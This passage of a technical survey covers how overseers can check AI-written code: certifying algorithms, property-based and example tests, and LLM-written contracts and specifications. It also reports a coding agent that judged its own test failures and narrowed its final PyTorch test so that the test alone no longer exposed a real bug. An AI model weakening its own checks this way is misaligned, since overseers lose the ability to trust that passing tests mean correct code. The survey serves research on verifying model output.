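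McConnell and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient if every road has a positive length. If roads of length zero ran in both directions between A and B, a program could wrongly claim distance 0 for both, and each claim would justify the other. Even a simple checker can therefore accept a wrong answer if its own precondition fails.

In optimization, the witness has to show that no better solution exists. Suppose we want to maximize x + y subject to x + 2y ≤ 4 and 2x + y ≤ 5. The solution x = 2, y = 1 gives 3. Adding a third of each constraint gives x + y ≤ 3, so no solution can do better.

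Other claims have no known fast check. A solution to a set of constraints is easy to test, but a proof that no solution exists may be exponentially long. Many solvers still produce such proofs, which a checker can verify step by step. It is similarly hard to prove that a tour through a list of cities is the shortest, although researchers did so for 85,900 cities by dividing the possible tours into groups and proving a minimum length for each group.

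*Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, every computation has a short certificate of its correctness. But the certificate only establishes that a given program produced a given output, so the incorrect `[1, 2]` that the faulty quicksort returns for `[2, 2, 1]` would also have a valid certificate.

All of these checks also need a precise definition of the task. When Mehlhorn and Näher wrote checkers for LEDA, they found hidden assumptions in their own specifications. One program, for example, assumed that every node of a network had a connection. For a task such as summarizing a report, nobody has a precise enough definition.

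### Asking a model for the witness

An overseer can ask a model to supply a witness with its answer, or to write a program that returns one on every run. The overseer then doesn't have to trust the model or understand its method. McConnell and colleagues point out that even if someone has tampered with the program, an output that passes the check is still correct. The model may sometimes give a right answer with a bad witness, and then the checker rejects it and the overseer has to ask again.

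The overseer does have to trust the checker. A single sorting checker works for every sorting program, so the overseer can write it once and use it on code from any model. The checker may also be short enough to prove correct, as *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* did for its sorting checker. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) explains that once a checker is proved correct, every answer it accepts is proved correct too.

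A reliable check also lets an overseer use an unreliable model. If a model is right three times out of four and its attempts are independent, the overseer needs an average of 1.33 attempts to get a correct answer. No wrong answer can pass the divisor check, however many the model submits, but a wrong product can pass Freivalds's test, so the risk of accepting one grows with each wrong attempt. If a model submits a thousand wrong products and each faces 20 trials, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 0.1%. Running 30 trials on each lowers that to about one in a million.

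## How many more errors do properties catch than example tests?

Most AI-written programs have no witness or ready-made checker, so the overseer has to test them. Adding properties to example tests seems to catch a fifth to a quarter more bugs than the examples alone. Published figures range from no gain to a fifty-fold gain, mostly because researchers have measured different things.

### Programs that already pass their tests

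One way to measure the gain is to count the programs that pass their example tests but fail a property. Holloway, Wang and colleagues did this in *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* with programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote for HumanEval and MBPP+, two collections of short Python exercises that come with example tests. Language models also wrote the properties. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the passing programs failed a property. Of the programs that also passed MBPP+'s second, hidden set of tests, 3.6% to 7.4% still failed a property.

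A model that writes both a program and its properties might repeat the same misunderstanding in both. Holloway and colleagues therefore rotated which models wrote the properties, and concluded that the rates were not due to models testing their own work.

The rates are an upper limit on the share of faulty programs that the properties caught, because some failures may be false alarms. When Holloway and colleagues checked failures by hand, 26% exposed errors in the benchmark's own reference solutions. This counts in favor of properties, because example tests whose expected outputs come from a faulty reference solution pass any program with the same fault and reject correct ones. The other 74% could be errors in the model's program or mistakes in the property.

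Mistaken properties are common enough to matter here. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write property-based tests for 16 HumanEval exercises. They had to remove at least one faulty test by hand for five of the exercises. If one exercise in twenty had a wrong property that nobody removed, false alarms alone could produce a failure rate of about 5%, which is in the middle of the range for the hidden tests.

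Properties find more errors in code from weaker models. *From Prompts to Properties* (2025) applied them to code from StarCoder and CodeLlama, two much older models, on HumanEval and the original MBPP. Between 18% and 23% of the solutions failed outright, and another 30% to 32% satisfied the properties only in part. These percentages are of all generated solutions, though, and many of the solutions that fell short would have failed ordinary tests too.

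### The same bugs, two kinds of test

A program that passes a few weak example tests and then fails a property might also have failed a better set of examples. To compare the two methods, researchers have to try both on the same bugs. Studies of agents that search for bugs in released software, such as the one by Naziri and colleagues, can't provide this comparison because nobody knows how many bugs the agents missed.

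HumanEval has 164 reference solutions, and 21 of them fail on HumanEval+, a version of the benchmark with about 80 times as many tests. Tanaka and colleagues took the 16 with a clear fault, such as a wrong answer at a boundary value or a very long running time, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write property-based tests and example tests for each. Each kind of test caught 11 of the 16 bugs, including two that the other kind missed, so together they caught 13.

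The two methods differed on only four bugs, too few to show that either is better. Even if properties had caught all four and examples none, the usual significance test would have given p = 0.125. The sample also favors examples, because it contains only bugs that a larger set of fixed tests had already exposed. It therefore excludes any bug that only a property could catch.

The individual errors that the example tests missed are more informative than the totals. One faulty solution computed Fibonacci numbers too slowly. It timed out when the generator drew positions up to 100, but the examples stopped at 35. Another solution was supposed to check all the keys of a dictionary (a table of labelled values) but checked only the first two. Random dictionaries of varying sizes exposed this error, which the model's own examples had missed.

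Example tests caught errors that property tests missed when the model included a specific unusual input. One function should have turned a string of two spaces into two underscores but returned only one. Claude used the two-space string as an example, but the generator never produced it. Another function failed on zero and negative numbers. The examples included 0, −1 and −7, but the same model had set its generator to start at 1.

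*PBT-Bench* offers a much larger comparison. Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and grouped them into 100 problems. For each problem, an agent receives the faulty library, its documentation and its existing tests, all of which pass, and writes new tests. A bug counts as found if at least one new test fails with the bug present and passes after the researchers remove it. A test with a wrong expected value normally fails both times, so false alarms do not inflate the scores.

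Each agent worked under two prompts. The open-ended prompt asked for a test that fails on the current library and did not mention properties. No agent used Hypothesis under this prompt, so the resulting tests were all example tests. The property prompt required Hypothesis, described common kinds of property and asked for at least five tests that together covered the documentation. It also set each test to run on 200 inputs, twice Hypothesis' default. The table shows the average share of each problem's bugs that the agents found.

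| Model | Open-ended prompt (example tests) | Property prompt | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | +6.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% | +5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | −3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% | +6.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | +24.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | −8.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | +41.9 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% | +20.3 |
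| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% | +22.9 |

A tenth configuration ran Opus 4.8 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with only the property prompt, and found 78.6%. The median gain across the nine models is 6.7 points. The differences for GLM, Gemini and DeepSeek could be chance. Grok's loss is probably not chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −15.0 to −1.7.

### Properties or thoroughness?

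Jing and colleagues warn against treating the 42-point increase for Opus 4.8 as strong evidence for properties. Under the open-ended prompt, Opus mostly stopped after exposing one bug. It wrote a median of two tests per problem, compared with eight for Sonnet 4.6. It found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but every bug in only 12%. An agent that found exactly one bug in each problem would find 100 of the 365 bugs, or 27%.

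The main instruction in the open-ended prompt was to write a test that fails, and Opus apparently took that literally, despite a note at the end that there might be several issues and that the agent should try to cover as many as possible. With the property prompt, where the instruction was to cover the whole specification, Opus wrote about 22 tests per problem.

To find out which part of the property prompt mattered, Jing and colleagues wrote a shorter version. It kept the requirement to use Hypothesis and cover the documentation, and dropped the list of property kinds, the target of five tests and the step-by-step template. On the problems they could compare, the results were:

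| Model | Open-ended prompt | Short property prompt | Full property prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 78.0% | 79.3% | 84.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 71.3% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.1% | 49.6% | 60.9% |

Opus gained nothing from the advice about which properties to write, while Qwen and DeepSeek did better with it. Neither the short prompt nor the advice made a statistically significant difference for Sonnet. DeepSeek's score dropped under the short prompt at least partly because it left no test file in 22% of those runs, mostly because it made malformed requests to its file editor. On the problems where it always left a file, its score rose from 59.3% to 62.2% with the short prompt and to 71.3% with the advice.

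Both property prompts asked for Hypothesis and for full coverage, so this experiment cannot separate their effects. That would take a prompt that asks for example tests and makes covering the whole documentation the main goal. Until someone runs one, the best guide to what properties add is probably Sonnet 4.6's gain of 6.7 points (confidence interval 1.5 to 11.4), since that model was fairly thorough even when the prompt didn't insist on it.

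The choice of bugs also favors properties. Jing and colleagues accepted a bug only if it broke a documented rule, a Hypothesis test could expose it without files, networks or clocks, and the library's existing tests missed it. They point out that many real bugs don't meet these conditions, including display errors and faults that depend on the order in which network messages arrive. The gain from properties would presumably be smaller in an ordinary mix of bugs.

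The gain also shrinks as the bug's trigger becomes more complicated. Averaged over the eight models in the original experiment, the property prompt raised the share of bugs found by about 14 percentage points when the trigger depends on a single condition, about 11 when several conditions must hold at once, and about 7 when the bug appears only across several function calls. Individual models differ a lot from these averages, but the order makes sense because Hypothesis already tries many simple boundary values by default, while a complicated trigger needs a generator designed for it.

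### Software that people wrote

The fifty-fold figure comes from Ravi and Coblenz, who ran the test suites of 40 Python projects against mutants and found that the average property-based test caught about 50 times as many as the average unit test. This compares single tests, not whole test suites. A property-based test tries 100 inputs by default, while a unit test often tries only one or a few, so the properties may have done no better per input. Several tests can also catch the same mutant, so 50 unit tests might catch more or fewer mutants than one property.

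Comparing errors caught per test is still useful to an overseer, because computer time is cheap but someone has to read each test before relying on it. One property is much quicker to read than 50 examples.

The most effective property-based tests in the same study looked for exceptions, checked types or checked that an item was in a collection. Ravi and Coblenz found these over 19 times more effective than other kinds, which suggests that many of the mutants were easy to catch. Tests for exceptions don't catch the plausible wrong answers that worry an overseer most.

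Counting per test also leaves out the people who never manage to write a property. In a small experiment from 2010, Claessen, Hughes and colleagues, in *Ranking Programs using Black Box Testing*, assigned 13 students by lot to QuickCheck or to HUnit, a tool for example tests, and gave them 50 minutes for each of three programming tasks. The quality of the finished programs did not differ significantly between the groups. For one task, a compact way to store sets of integers, the researchers also ran each student's tests against everyone's programs and counted how many faulty programs the tests exposed:

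| Group | Faulty programs each student's tests exposed |
|---|---|
| QuickCheck | 0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 10, 11 |
| HUnit | 0, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

The worst of the three working QuickCheck suites matched the best HUnit suite. But four of the seven students using QuickCheck exposed no faulty programs, three of them because they submitted no tests. On average, the HUnit group exposed more faulty programs, 5.2 against 4.1. Claessen and colleagues say that 13 students are too few for firm conclusions, and the strict time limit probably hurt the group with the less familiar task. Grok's losses in *PBT-Bench* may reflect a similar problem, in that the model writes passable example tests but worse properties.

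### Weak and strong properties

An overseer who uses properties must also decide how much they should demand. *What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues, 2012) tested this on EiffelBase, the standard library of Meyer's language Eiffel, which had been in use for more than 20 years. Its programmers had already written ordinary contracts. The researchers wrote stronger postconditions and invariants for 21 classes without changing the code. They then ran the same random testing tool on both versions for a total of 1,680 hours, generating nearly 87 million test cases.

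One of the functions inserts a list into another list, just after a cursor. The ordinary postcondition required that the new length be the sum of the two old lengths and that the cursor stay where it was. The strong postcondition required the result to be everything up to the cursor, then the inserted list, then the rest of the original list. When the cursor stood before the first element, the function put the new list one place too late, so inserting u-n into f-o-l-d gave f-u-n-o-l-d instead of u-n-f-o-l-d. The ordinary contract could not have caught this error, because the length was right and the cursor had not moved.

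Testing found 48 faults in the code with ordinary contracts and 103 with strong contracts, including 41 of those 48. The library's developers confirmed 107 of the 110 distinct faults as real bugs. Polikarpova and colleagues report that the ordinary contracts could not have detected any of the 62 faults found only with strong contracts, so more testing time would not have revealed them.

The strong contracts missed seven faults that the ordinary ones had caught. They missed four of these because the researchers had tightened some preconditions on trees, which ruled out the inputs that triggered the faults.

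Strong contracts also located faults more accurately. One class stores a set, which should never contain duplicates. A faulty `replace` function could introduce a duplicate, and with ordinary contracts the failure appeared only later, when a correct `remove` function deleted just one of the two copies. The stronger invariant failed in `replace` itself. Testing produced 12 failures that pointed to the wrong place with ordinary contracts and one with strong contracts.

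Writing the strong contracts took about one person-month, plus a week of trial runs to correct them, or about four bugs found per person-day. The contracts had 0.46 units of specification per unit of code, up from 0.20, compared with the 1.5 to 9 that Polikarpova and colleagues cite for proofs of correctness. In a smaller trial in C#, a bachelor's student wrote contracts for nine classes in about 50 hours, and testing then found nine faults.

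This is the best controlled of these experiments, because the code and the testing tool were the same and only the contracts differed in any important way. But it compares properties with better properties, not with example tests. Lists, sets and trees are also unusually easy to specify in full because, unlike a billing system, each corresponds to a familiar mathematical object.

### Why the two kinds miss different bugs

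A single example test can catch errors that a loose property misses. One property Claude wrote for the Fibonacci function required only that the result not be negative. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy that property on every input but fail an example test that expected 55 for the tenth number.

Example tests also suit rare inputs that a person or model can name in advance. Suppose a generator builds strings of at least two characters and picks each character with equal probability from 95 options. About one string in 9,000 will end in two spaces, so a test with 100 strings has roughly a 1% chance of including one. Writing such a string as an example takes a few seconds. Hypothesis lets a programmer attach fixed examples to a property-based test, but someone still has to think of them.

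Properties work better than example tests when the test author doesn't know which input triggers the bug or can't easily work out the right output. Jing and colleagues classified 20 failed attempts for each of the eight original models under each prompt. Under the open-ended prompt, wrong expected values caused 59% of the failures, and tests whose few inputs never triggered the bug caused 32%. Under the property prompt, wrong assertions caused 21%, and the over-strict filters and wrong ranges described earlier caused most of the rest. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 excluded equal values from a test for a bug that only equal values trigger.

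Tanaka and colleagues saw a similar pattern. They threw out 48 of the 468 example tests that Claude wrote (about 10%) and 7 of its 146 property-based tests (about 5%). To write an example test for a sorting function, the model has to sort a list correctly, but it can write the property with only a definition of "sorted". *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (2025), which uses failed properties to repair code, starts from the same observation.

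Combining properties with example tests works well because the two methods fail for different reasons. In *PBT-Bench*, Sonnet 4.6 with the property prompt found 317 of the 365 bugs in at least two of its three runs. Jing and colleagues then looked for the model and prompt that would add the most new bugs to those 317. The best choice was Sonnet's own example tests, which added 30 and brought the total to 95%. Properties from a different model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, would have added fewer, even though they reliably found 303 bugs by themselves.

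The estimate of a fifth to a quarter comes from these results. Sonnet's example tests found about 76% of the bugs in an average run, so going to 95% is a gain of about a quarter, although the two percentages count a bug as found in slightly different ways. In the study by Tanaka and colleagues, adding properties to examples raised the total from 11 bugs to 13, a gain of just under a fifth. Some of the improvement must come simply from having more tests. The gain should be larger for an overseer who starts with a few weak examples, and may be almost nothing for one who adds weak properties to good examples.

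Across both kinds of test, the eight original models together reliably found all but two of the bugs in *PBT-Bench*. One of those two was in a library for two-way dictionaries, whose `update` function replaced the existing contents instead of adding to them when its argument was another two-way dictionary. About 70% of random inputs expose the bug once a test makes that call, but the agents hardly ever wrote a test that made it.

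## How well do language models write properties and contracts?

Language models write useful property-based tests when they can run and revise the tests, although someone still has to separate real failures from false alarms. They are less reliable at writing a full contract in one attempt. A property is unsound if it rejects a correct output, which wastes the overseer's time, and incomplete if it accepts an incorrect one, which lets bugs through.

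### From single prompts to agents

In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), Vikram and colleagues gave models the documentation of 40 functions from ten Python libraries and asked for Hypothesis tests. The best results came from GPT-4 when one prompt asked for up to five properties in plain English and a second asked for tests of them. Naziri and colleagues report that about 42% of those tests ran without error and passed. The libraries were popular, so most of the failures were probably due to mistakes in the tests rather than bugs in the libraries.

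The model never saw what happened when its tests ran, so it could not fix them. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that can. It consists of a long prompt for Claude Code, which they ran with the model Opus 4.1, and it works in six steps:

1. The agent works out whether its target is a file, a module or a single function.
2. It reads the source code and the documentation.
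3. It proposes properties, such as round trips, and looks at the code that calls the target to learn which inputs are valid. The prompt forbids properties that the agent merely thinks are true. There must be strong evidence for them in the documentation, the comments or the way other code uses the function.
4. It writes a Hypothesis test for each property.
5. It runs the tests. When one fails, it asks whether the failure is reproducible, whether a caller could really supply that input and whether the code claims to have the property. If it decides that the failure is a false alarm, it revises the test and runs it again. When a test passes, it checks that the test is meaningful.
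6. It writes a bug report for each remaining failure, with a short script that reproduces it and, if possible, a patch.

The fifth step is the big change from 2023. It is also risky because an agent that judges its own test failures can dismiss a real bug and rewrite the test until it passes. Naziri and colleagues saw something close to this in PyTorch, a deep learning library. The agent found that a function failed on one kind of call and reported the failure, but its final test no longer generated such calls, so the test alone would have missed the bug. Naziri and colleagues recommend that these agents record every input they exclude.

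Maaz and colleagues ran their agent on 933 modules from 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 bug reports. Opus 4.1 scored all the reports, and the researchers checked a random 50 of the top-scoring 80% by hand. They considered 28 (56%) to be valid bugs, and 16 (32%) to be valid and worth reporting. Two researchers judged each report separately and often disagreed until they discussed it, so "valid" is partly a matter of opinion. The team then wrote a better scoring guide. Using it, Opus gave full marks to 21 reports, of which 18 (86%) were valid.

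The whole run cost $5,474, or $5.56 per report. With 56% of reports valid, that is about $10 per valid bug, and a bug worth reporting cost about $17. Both figures assume that the bottom fifth of reports, which nobody sampled, were as good as the rest. If none of them were valid, a valid bug would have cost about $12. All of these amounts are small compared with the cost of an hour of a programmer's time.

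The bugs were ordinary mistakes that simple properties exposed. A function in an Amazon cloud library was supposed to split a dictionary into chunks, but it returned the first chunk over and over. This violated the property that the chunks should combine into the original dictionary. In NumPy, a widely used numerical library, a random number generator sometimes returned negative numbers, which it should never do.

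Another report shows how an obvious property can be wrong. The agent tested whether a function that calculates the date of Easter always returns a Sunday, and in some years it did not. The maintainers explained that this was intended, because the function can also give the date in the older Julian calendar, but they agreed that the behavior was confusing.

### Beyond Python libraries

Naziri and colleagues tried the same agent, now running on Opus 5, on ten programs: two deep learning libraries, two databases, two system utilities, two compilers and two engines for serving language models. Most of these programs take text in their own language, such as a database query or a C program, and random text is almost never valid. For the databases, utilities and compilers, the researchers supplied a short piece of code that runs the program and returns its output, which took about 30 minutes for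 each kind of program. The agent wrote all the properties, generators and oracles.

One of its tests was for cronie, which runs jobs on a schedule and has a command, `cronnext`, that lists when a job will run. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the scheduling rules in the manual, generated random schedules and compared the model's run times with those listed by `cronnext`. If the day-of-week field is `*/2`, the job should run every second day from Sunday (Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday). When the period being listed began on a Sunday, `cronnext` also included midnight on Monday.

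Naziri and colleagues reported 180 bugs to the programs' maintainers, who have confirmed 109, rejected 3 and not yet decided on 68. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new and 44 duplicated other people's reports. The researchers counted a duplicate only if the first public report came after the model's training data ended, since otherwise the bug might have been in that data. Each of the ten programs had at least one new confirmed bug.

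Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. In the other 156 cases the program returned a wrong result. For example, a text-replacement function in the database ArangoDB returned `null` instead of an empty string when given an empty string. Ravi and Coblenz had found tests for exceptions especially effective, but their study used mutants. The bugs left in mature software are probably less obvious, since users notice crashes.

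In a sample of 500 tests, 78% of the properties came from the developers' documentation and 14% came from code. Using documentation helps an overseer, because a property that a model infers from faulty code may just describe the fault. About 54% of the tests checked a condition on a single result, and 41% compared the result with another run or another implementation.

Companies have begun to report larger totals. Keles (2026) says in *Ephyra* that the software company Datadog found 535 previously unknown bugs in 26 systems using its testing library for coding agents.

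The agents must also have missed some bugs, as the agents in PBT-Bench did. Naziri and colleagues also ran MetaMut, a tool designed to crash compilers, on the two compilers, and it found 23 crashes. The agent's tests found 4, none of which were among MetaMut's 23.

### Raw failures and reported bugs

Maintainers rejected under 2% of the reports, yet most of the failures the agent's tests produced were false alarms. In a separate part of the study, Naziri and colleagues had the agent write 2,352 tests, covering 30 features of each program, and ran them on fresh random inputs. The tests produced 627 distinct failures. Two of the researchers examined a random sample of 30 and found that only 9 were real (30%, 95% confidence interval 17% to 48%).

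The two figures are compatible because they describe different stages. The 30% applies to failures before any filtering. In the bug hunt, a language model first discarded the failures it considered false alarms and merged those with the same cause. The researchers then read each remaining candidate, reproduced it on the newest version of the program and wrote a self-contained example. Maintainers saw only the failures that passed both steps. If 30 of 100 raw failures are real, and filtering keeps all 30 plus one false alarm, 97% of the resulting reports are real.

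The rejection rate could also rise, because maintainers have not decided on more than a third of the reports. Even if they rejected all of those, 61% of the 180 would still be confirmed bugs. For PostgreSQL, the other database, maintainers have decided on only one report in nine.

Nobody reviewed the failures that the model discarded, so it is unknown how many real bugs the filter threw away. This is acceptable when the goal is to find some bugs, but an overseer deciding whether to accept a program may miss the bug that should have led to its rejection.

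When an overseer checks new AI-written code, more than 30% of the test failures should reveal real bugs, because new code probably has more bugs to find than these ten programs, which have had years of testing. If a set of tests raises seven false alarms and exposes three bugs, 30% of the failures are real. That share would rise to 81% if the tests raised seven false alarms on a buggier program and exposed 30 bugs.

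Naziri and colleagues also compared the agent, which runs and revises its tests, with the 2023 method, which wrote tests from the documentation without running them. Both used Opus 5. The 2023 method wrote almost three times as many tests for about the same money. Its tests produced 1,298 distinct failures, and 4 in a sample of 30 were real. That rate implies about 170 real failures, compared with about 190 for the agent. The samples are too small to say which method found more real failures, but the agent's user would have had roughly half as many failures to sort through.

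### Contracts for every valid input

A contract is harder to write than a property-based test in that it must state explicitly which inputs are valid, because a tool may check it on any input the precondition allows. Whoever writes a property-based test also writes the generator, and can leave out awkward inputs there.

An early project, nl2postcond by Endres and colleagues, used models to turn a function's description into a postcondition written as a single assertion. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) uses one function to show common problems with this approach. The function should return the largest prime factor of n, where n is greater than 1 and not prime. The model's postcondition required the result to be prime and to divide n. This is incomplete, because for n = 12 it accepts 2 when the correct answer is 3. It also doesn't restrict n to valid inputs, so a tool that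 tried n = 1 reported a bug in correct code.

Richter and Wehrheim changed the request and asked for a precondition as well. They tested both prompts on HumanEval+, which gives a correct solution and a description of the valid inputs for each exercise. They checked the results with CrossHair, a tool that analyzes Python code to find inputs that break an assertion. The results for GPT-5 were:

| Check on what GPT-5 wrote | Postcondition only | Full contract |
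|---|---|---|
| The correct solution passes on the benchmark's test inputs | 86.6% | 89.0% |
| CrossHair finds no invalid input or false alarm within 60 seconds | 13.0% | 81.1% |

The two prompts look equally good in the first row because the benchmark's inputs are all valid. The difference in the second row comes mostly from preconditions. When the researchers added the correct precondition to both kinds of output, the gap shrank to about 10 points. So the 13% mainly reflects the prompt's lack of instructions about inputs.

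The contracts were less good at catching errors. At most 40% of GPT-5's contracts both passed CrossHair's check and caught every faulty program in a set of mutants, typically about 55 per exercise. Richter and Wehrheim also tried 31 real bugs from solutions to introductory programming tasks. CrossHair found 19 of these with human-written contracts, 14 with the models' full contracts, and between 3 and 5 with the models' postconditions alone.

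One contract written by the model exposed a mismatch between a problem's description and its reference solution that the benchmark's creators had missed. The description of a square root function required the square of the result to be within a given margin of the input, and the model wrote this as "less than the margin". The reference solution also accepted a difference equal to the margin. For an input of 2 and a margin of 0.25, it returned 1.5, whose square is 2.25, which violates the contract. A person had to decide whether to change the code or the description.

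*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) set a stricter task, requiring conditions that were both sound and complete. It used 40 new exercises, written so that models could not have memorized the answers. The models wrote each condition as an ordinary Python function that returns true or false. The best of the 24 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right 78% of the time, and the best open models were right 47% of the time. All of these models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the mistakes are still informative.

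Preconditions were generally easier than postconditions, and the hardest postconditions needed a loop or recursion. All 24 models failed on one exercise, which was to find the string with the longest run of a single repeated letter. Claude's answer passed 93% of the tests. It failed on strings such as "11" because it counted repeated digits although the description specified letters, a mistake a human reader could easily make.

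Near misses like this are hard to spot. Prasetya and colleagues wrote tests that ran every branch of each program. Of the Claude-written postconditions that passed those tests, 9.6% failed when the researchers added automatically generated tests.

### Assertions inside the code

An assertion in the middle of a program can show which step went wrong. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a program that merges overlapping intervals. The program should first sort the intervals by start, but the faulty version sorts them by end. If an assertion just after the sort requires the starts to be in order, it fails on the intervals 10–20 and 1–100.

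It is easy to write a useless assertion for the middle of an interval-merging algorithm. "The number of intervals is at least zero" is always true, and "no two intervals overlap" fails on a correct program because the merging has not happened yet. To write a good assertion, the model has to understand how the algorithm works and what should be true halfway through.

Without extra training, the coding models that Le-Anh and colleagues tried were poor at writing assertions and postconditions. The largest, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 63% for assertions that hold when the program is correct and 26% for catching mutants. Its postconditions held more often, at 77%, but caught about as few mutants.

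They then built training data by running candidate assertions. A stronger model inserted assertions into correct programs, then revised them based on which assertions failed and which mutants went undetected. The researchers kept an example only if every assertion held on all runs of the correct program and the assertions together caught at least 90% of the mutants they could reasonably have caught. After training on these examples, the 32B model scored 81% for holding on correct programs and 68% for catching mutants. A 7B version improved from 17% to 78% at catching mutants, but its assertions still held on correct programs only 44% of the time.

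Much of the original weakness therefore seems to have come from a lack of training. The benefit to an overseer was smaller. When a 14-billion-parameter model judged whether programs were correct, the assertions raised its score from 0.28 to 0.38, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Le-Anh and colleagues tested only the Qwen2.5-Coder family, and stronger models may need this kind of training less.

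### Is writing the check easier than writing the program?

The generator–verifier gap is the hope that checking an output is easier than producing it. Running a property on an output is easy, but someone has to write the property first. If writing the property is harder for a model than writing the program, the model can produce code that it cannot specify.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models write code and specifications for 1,006 problems from programming competitions. Given the same description, a model had to write either a Rust program or a specification for Verus, a tool that can check proofs that Rust code meets its specification on all inputs. A specification counted as correct if its precondition was equivalent to an expert-approved one and its postcondition accepted correct outputs and rejected incorrect ones. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for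 97.5% of the problems and correct specifications for 57.2%. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 95.4% and 27.2%.

These numbers seem to contradict the assumption that checking is easier, but part of the gap comes from unfamiliar notation. Models have seen a great deal of Rust and very little Verus. Syntax errors caused 72% of GPT-5.5's failed specifications and 49% of Opus 4.7's. Leaving those out changes the picture considerably:

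| Model | Correct code | Correct specification | Correct among specifications without syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 83% |
| Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.9% | 7.9% | 16% |

Syntax errors account for at most about three quarters of GPT-5.5's gap and half of Opus 4.7's. These figures assume that every specification with a syntax error was otherwise correct. Some must have had other mistakes too, so the true shares are lower.

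Another result also points to notation. Models wrote worse code when Xie and colleagues added the correct specification to the description, with Opus 4.7 dropping from 95.4% to 80.6%. Models often copied number types that exist only in Verus specifications into the program, which then did not compile. Some also turned a statement such as "for all pairs of elements" directly into a loop over all pairs, which made the program run out of time.

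The remaining errors differ between the two leading models. GPT-5.5's were mostly in the preconditions, where the scoring required an exact match. Among its specifications without syntax errors, at most about 5% had a wrong postcondition, which is not far from its 2.5% error rate on code. For Opus 4.7, the share was between 31% and 42%. So the strongest model in the study could usually specify correct output when it made no syntax errors, though those problems may have been easier than average.

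The comparison also puts specifications at a disadvantage in two ways. The problems are public, so models may have seen solutions to them during training, while the specifications were new. Each model also had only one attempt, without seeing any error messages. Verus reports syntax errors, and a coding agent could correct many of them. Xie and colleagues tested this kind of repair on proofs but not on specifications. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5's success rate for proofs rose from 14.5% after one round of repair to 48.5% after ten.

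The way the researchers built the benchmark gives a rough idea of what an agent can do. An agent running on GPT-5.3-Codex, with access to worked examples and the verifier, drafted most of the specifications. Reviewers later corrected 132 of the 1,006, or 13%. That is much better than any single-attempt score, but experts sometimes helped the agent, and the researchers dropped the problems that nobody could verify in the time allowed.

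The models in the study date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones will probably do better, especially on syntax. An overseer can also avoid the notation problem by asking for properties in the program's own language, as Prasetya and colleagues did, or for a slow, simple second implementation to compare against. Mistakes of substance would remain, and they are harder to notice because the tools accept them.

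Xie and colleagues asked Opus 4.7 to write a program that finds the first and last positions of a number in an ordered list, along with a specification and a proof. The program was correct and passed every test, and Verus accepted the proof. But the specification's postcondition required only that the result contain two numbers, so a program that always returned `[0, 0]` would also have satisfied it. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification for the same task, but Verus rejected its proof.

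## Who should write the properties?

Opus 4.7 wrote both the list-searching program for Xie and colleagues and its weak specification, which a program returning `[0, 0]` would satisfy. An overseer can instead get properties from a second model, a person, or an existing document such as a manual. The best arrangement is probably for a second model to draft properties from the request and any documentation, and for a person to settle whatever the request leaves unclear, before anyone writes the program. Properties from the code's author are still worth having, but passing them is weaker evidence that the code is correct.

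### Shared errors

A property that a model infers from the code can repeat the code's mistake. Someone who saw only the faulty quicksort could reasonably conclude that it should sort a list and remove repeats. They would then check that the output is in order and contains no number twice, and the faulty code would pass on every list.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens with ordinary tests. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests for each faulty change without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code, while 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it by doing the opposite. The ratio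 would be worse in practice, because test-writing tools usually repair or discard any test that fails on the current code, including those that reveal a fault.

A test that enforces a fault also fails when a programmer fixes the fault, and someone then has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong. Between 83% and 91% of these tests still enforced their fault after several later changes to the project.

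Hiding the code from whoever writes the properties prevents this copying, but the code and the properties can still rest on the same misreading of the request. Suppose the user in Lahiri's "remove duplicates" example wants every repeated number gone, but the model writes code that keeps one copy of each. If the same model also writes the property, the property will probably require every number in the input to appear exactly once in the result. The program will then pass on every list, so testing more inputs won't reveal the mistake.

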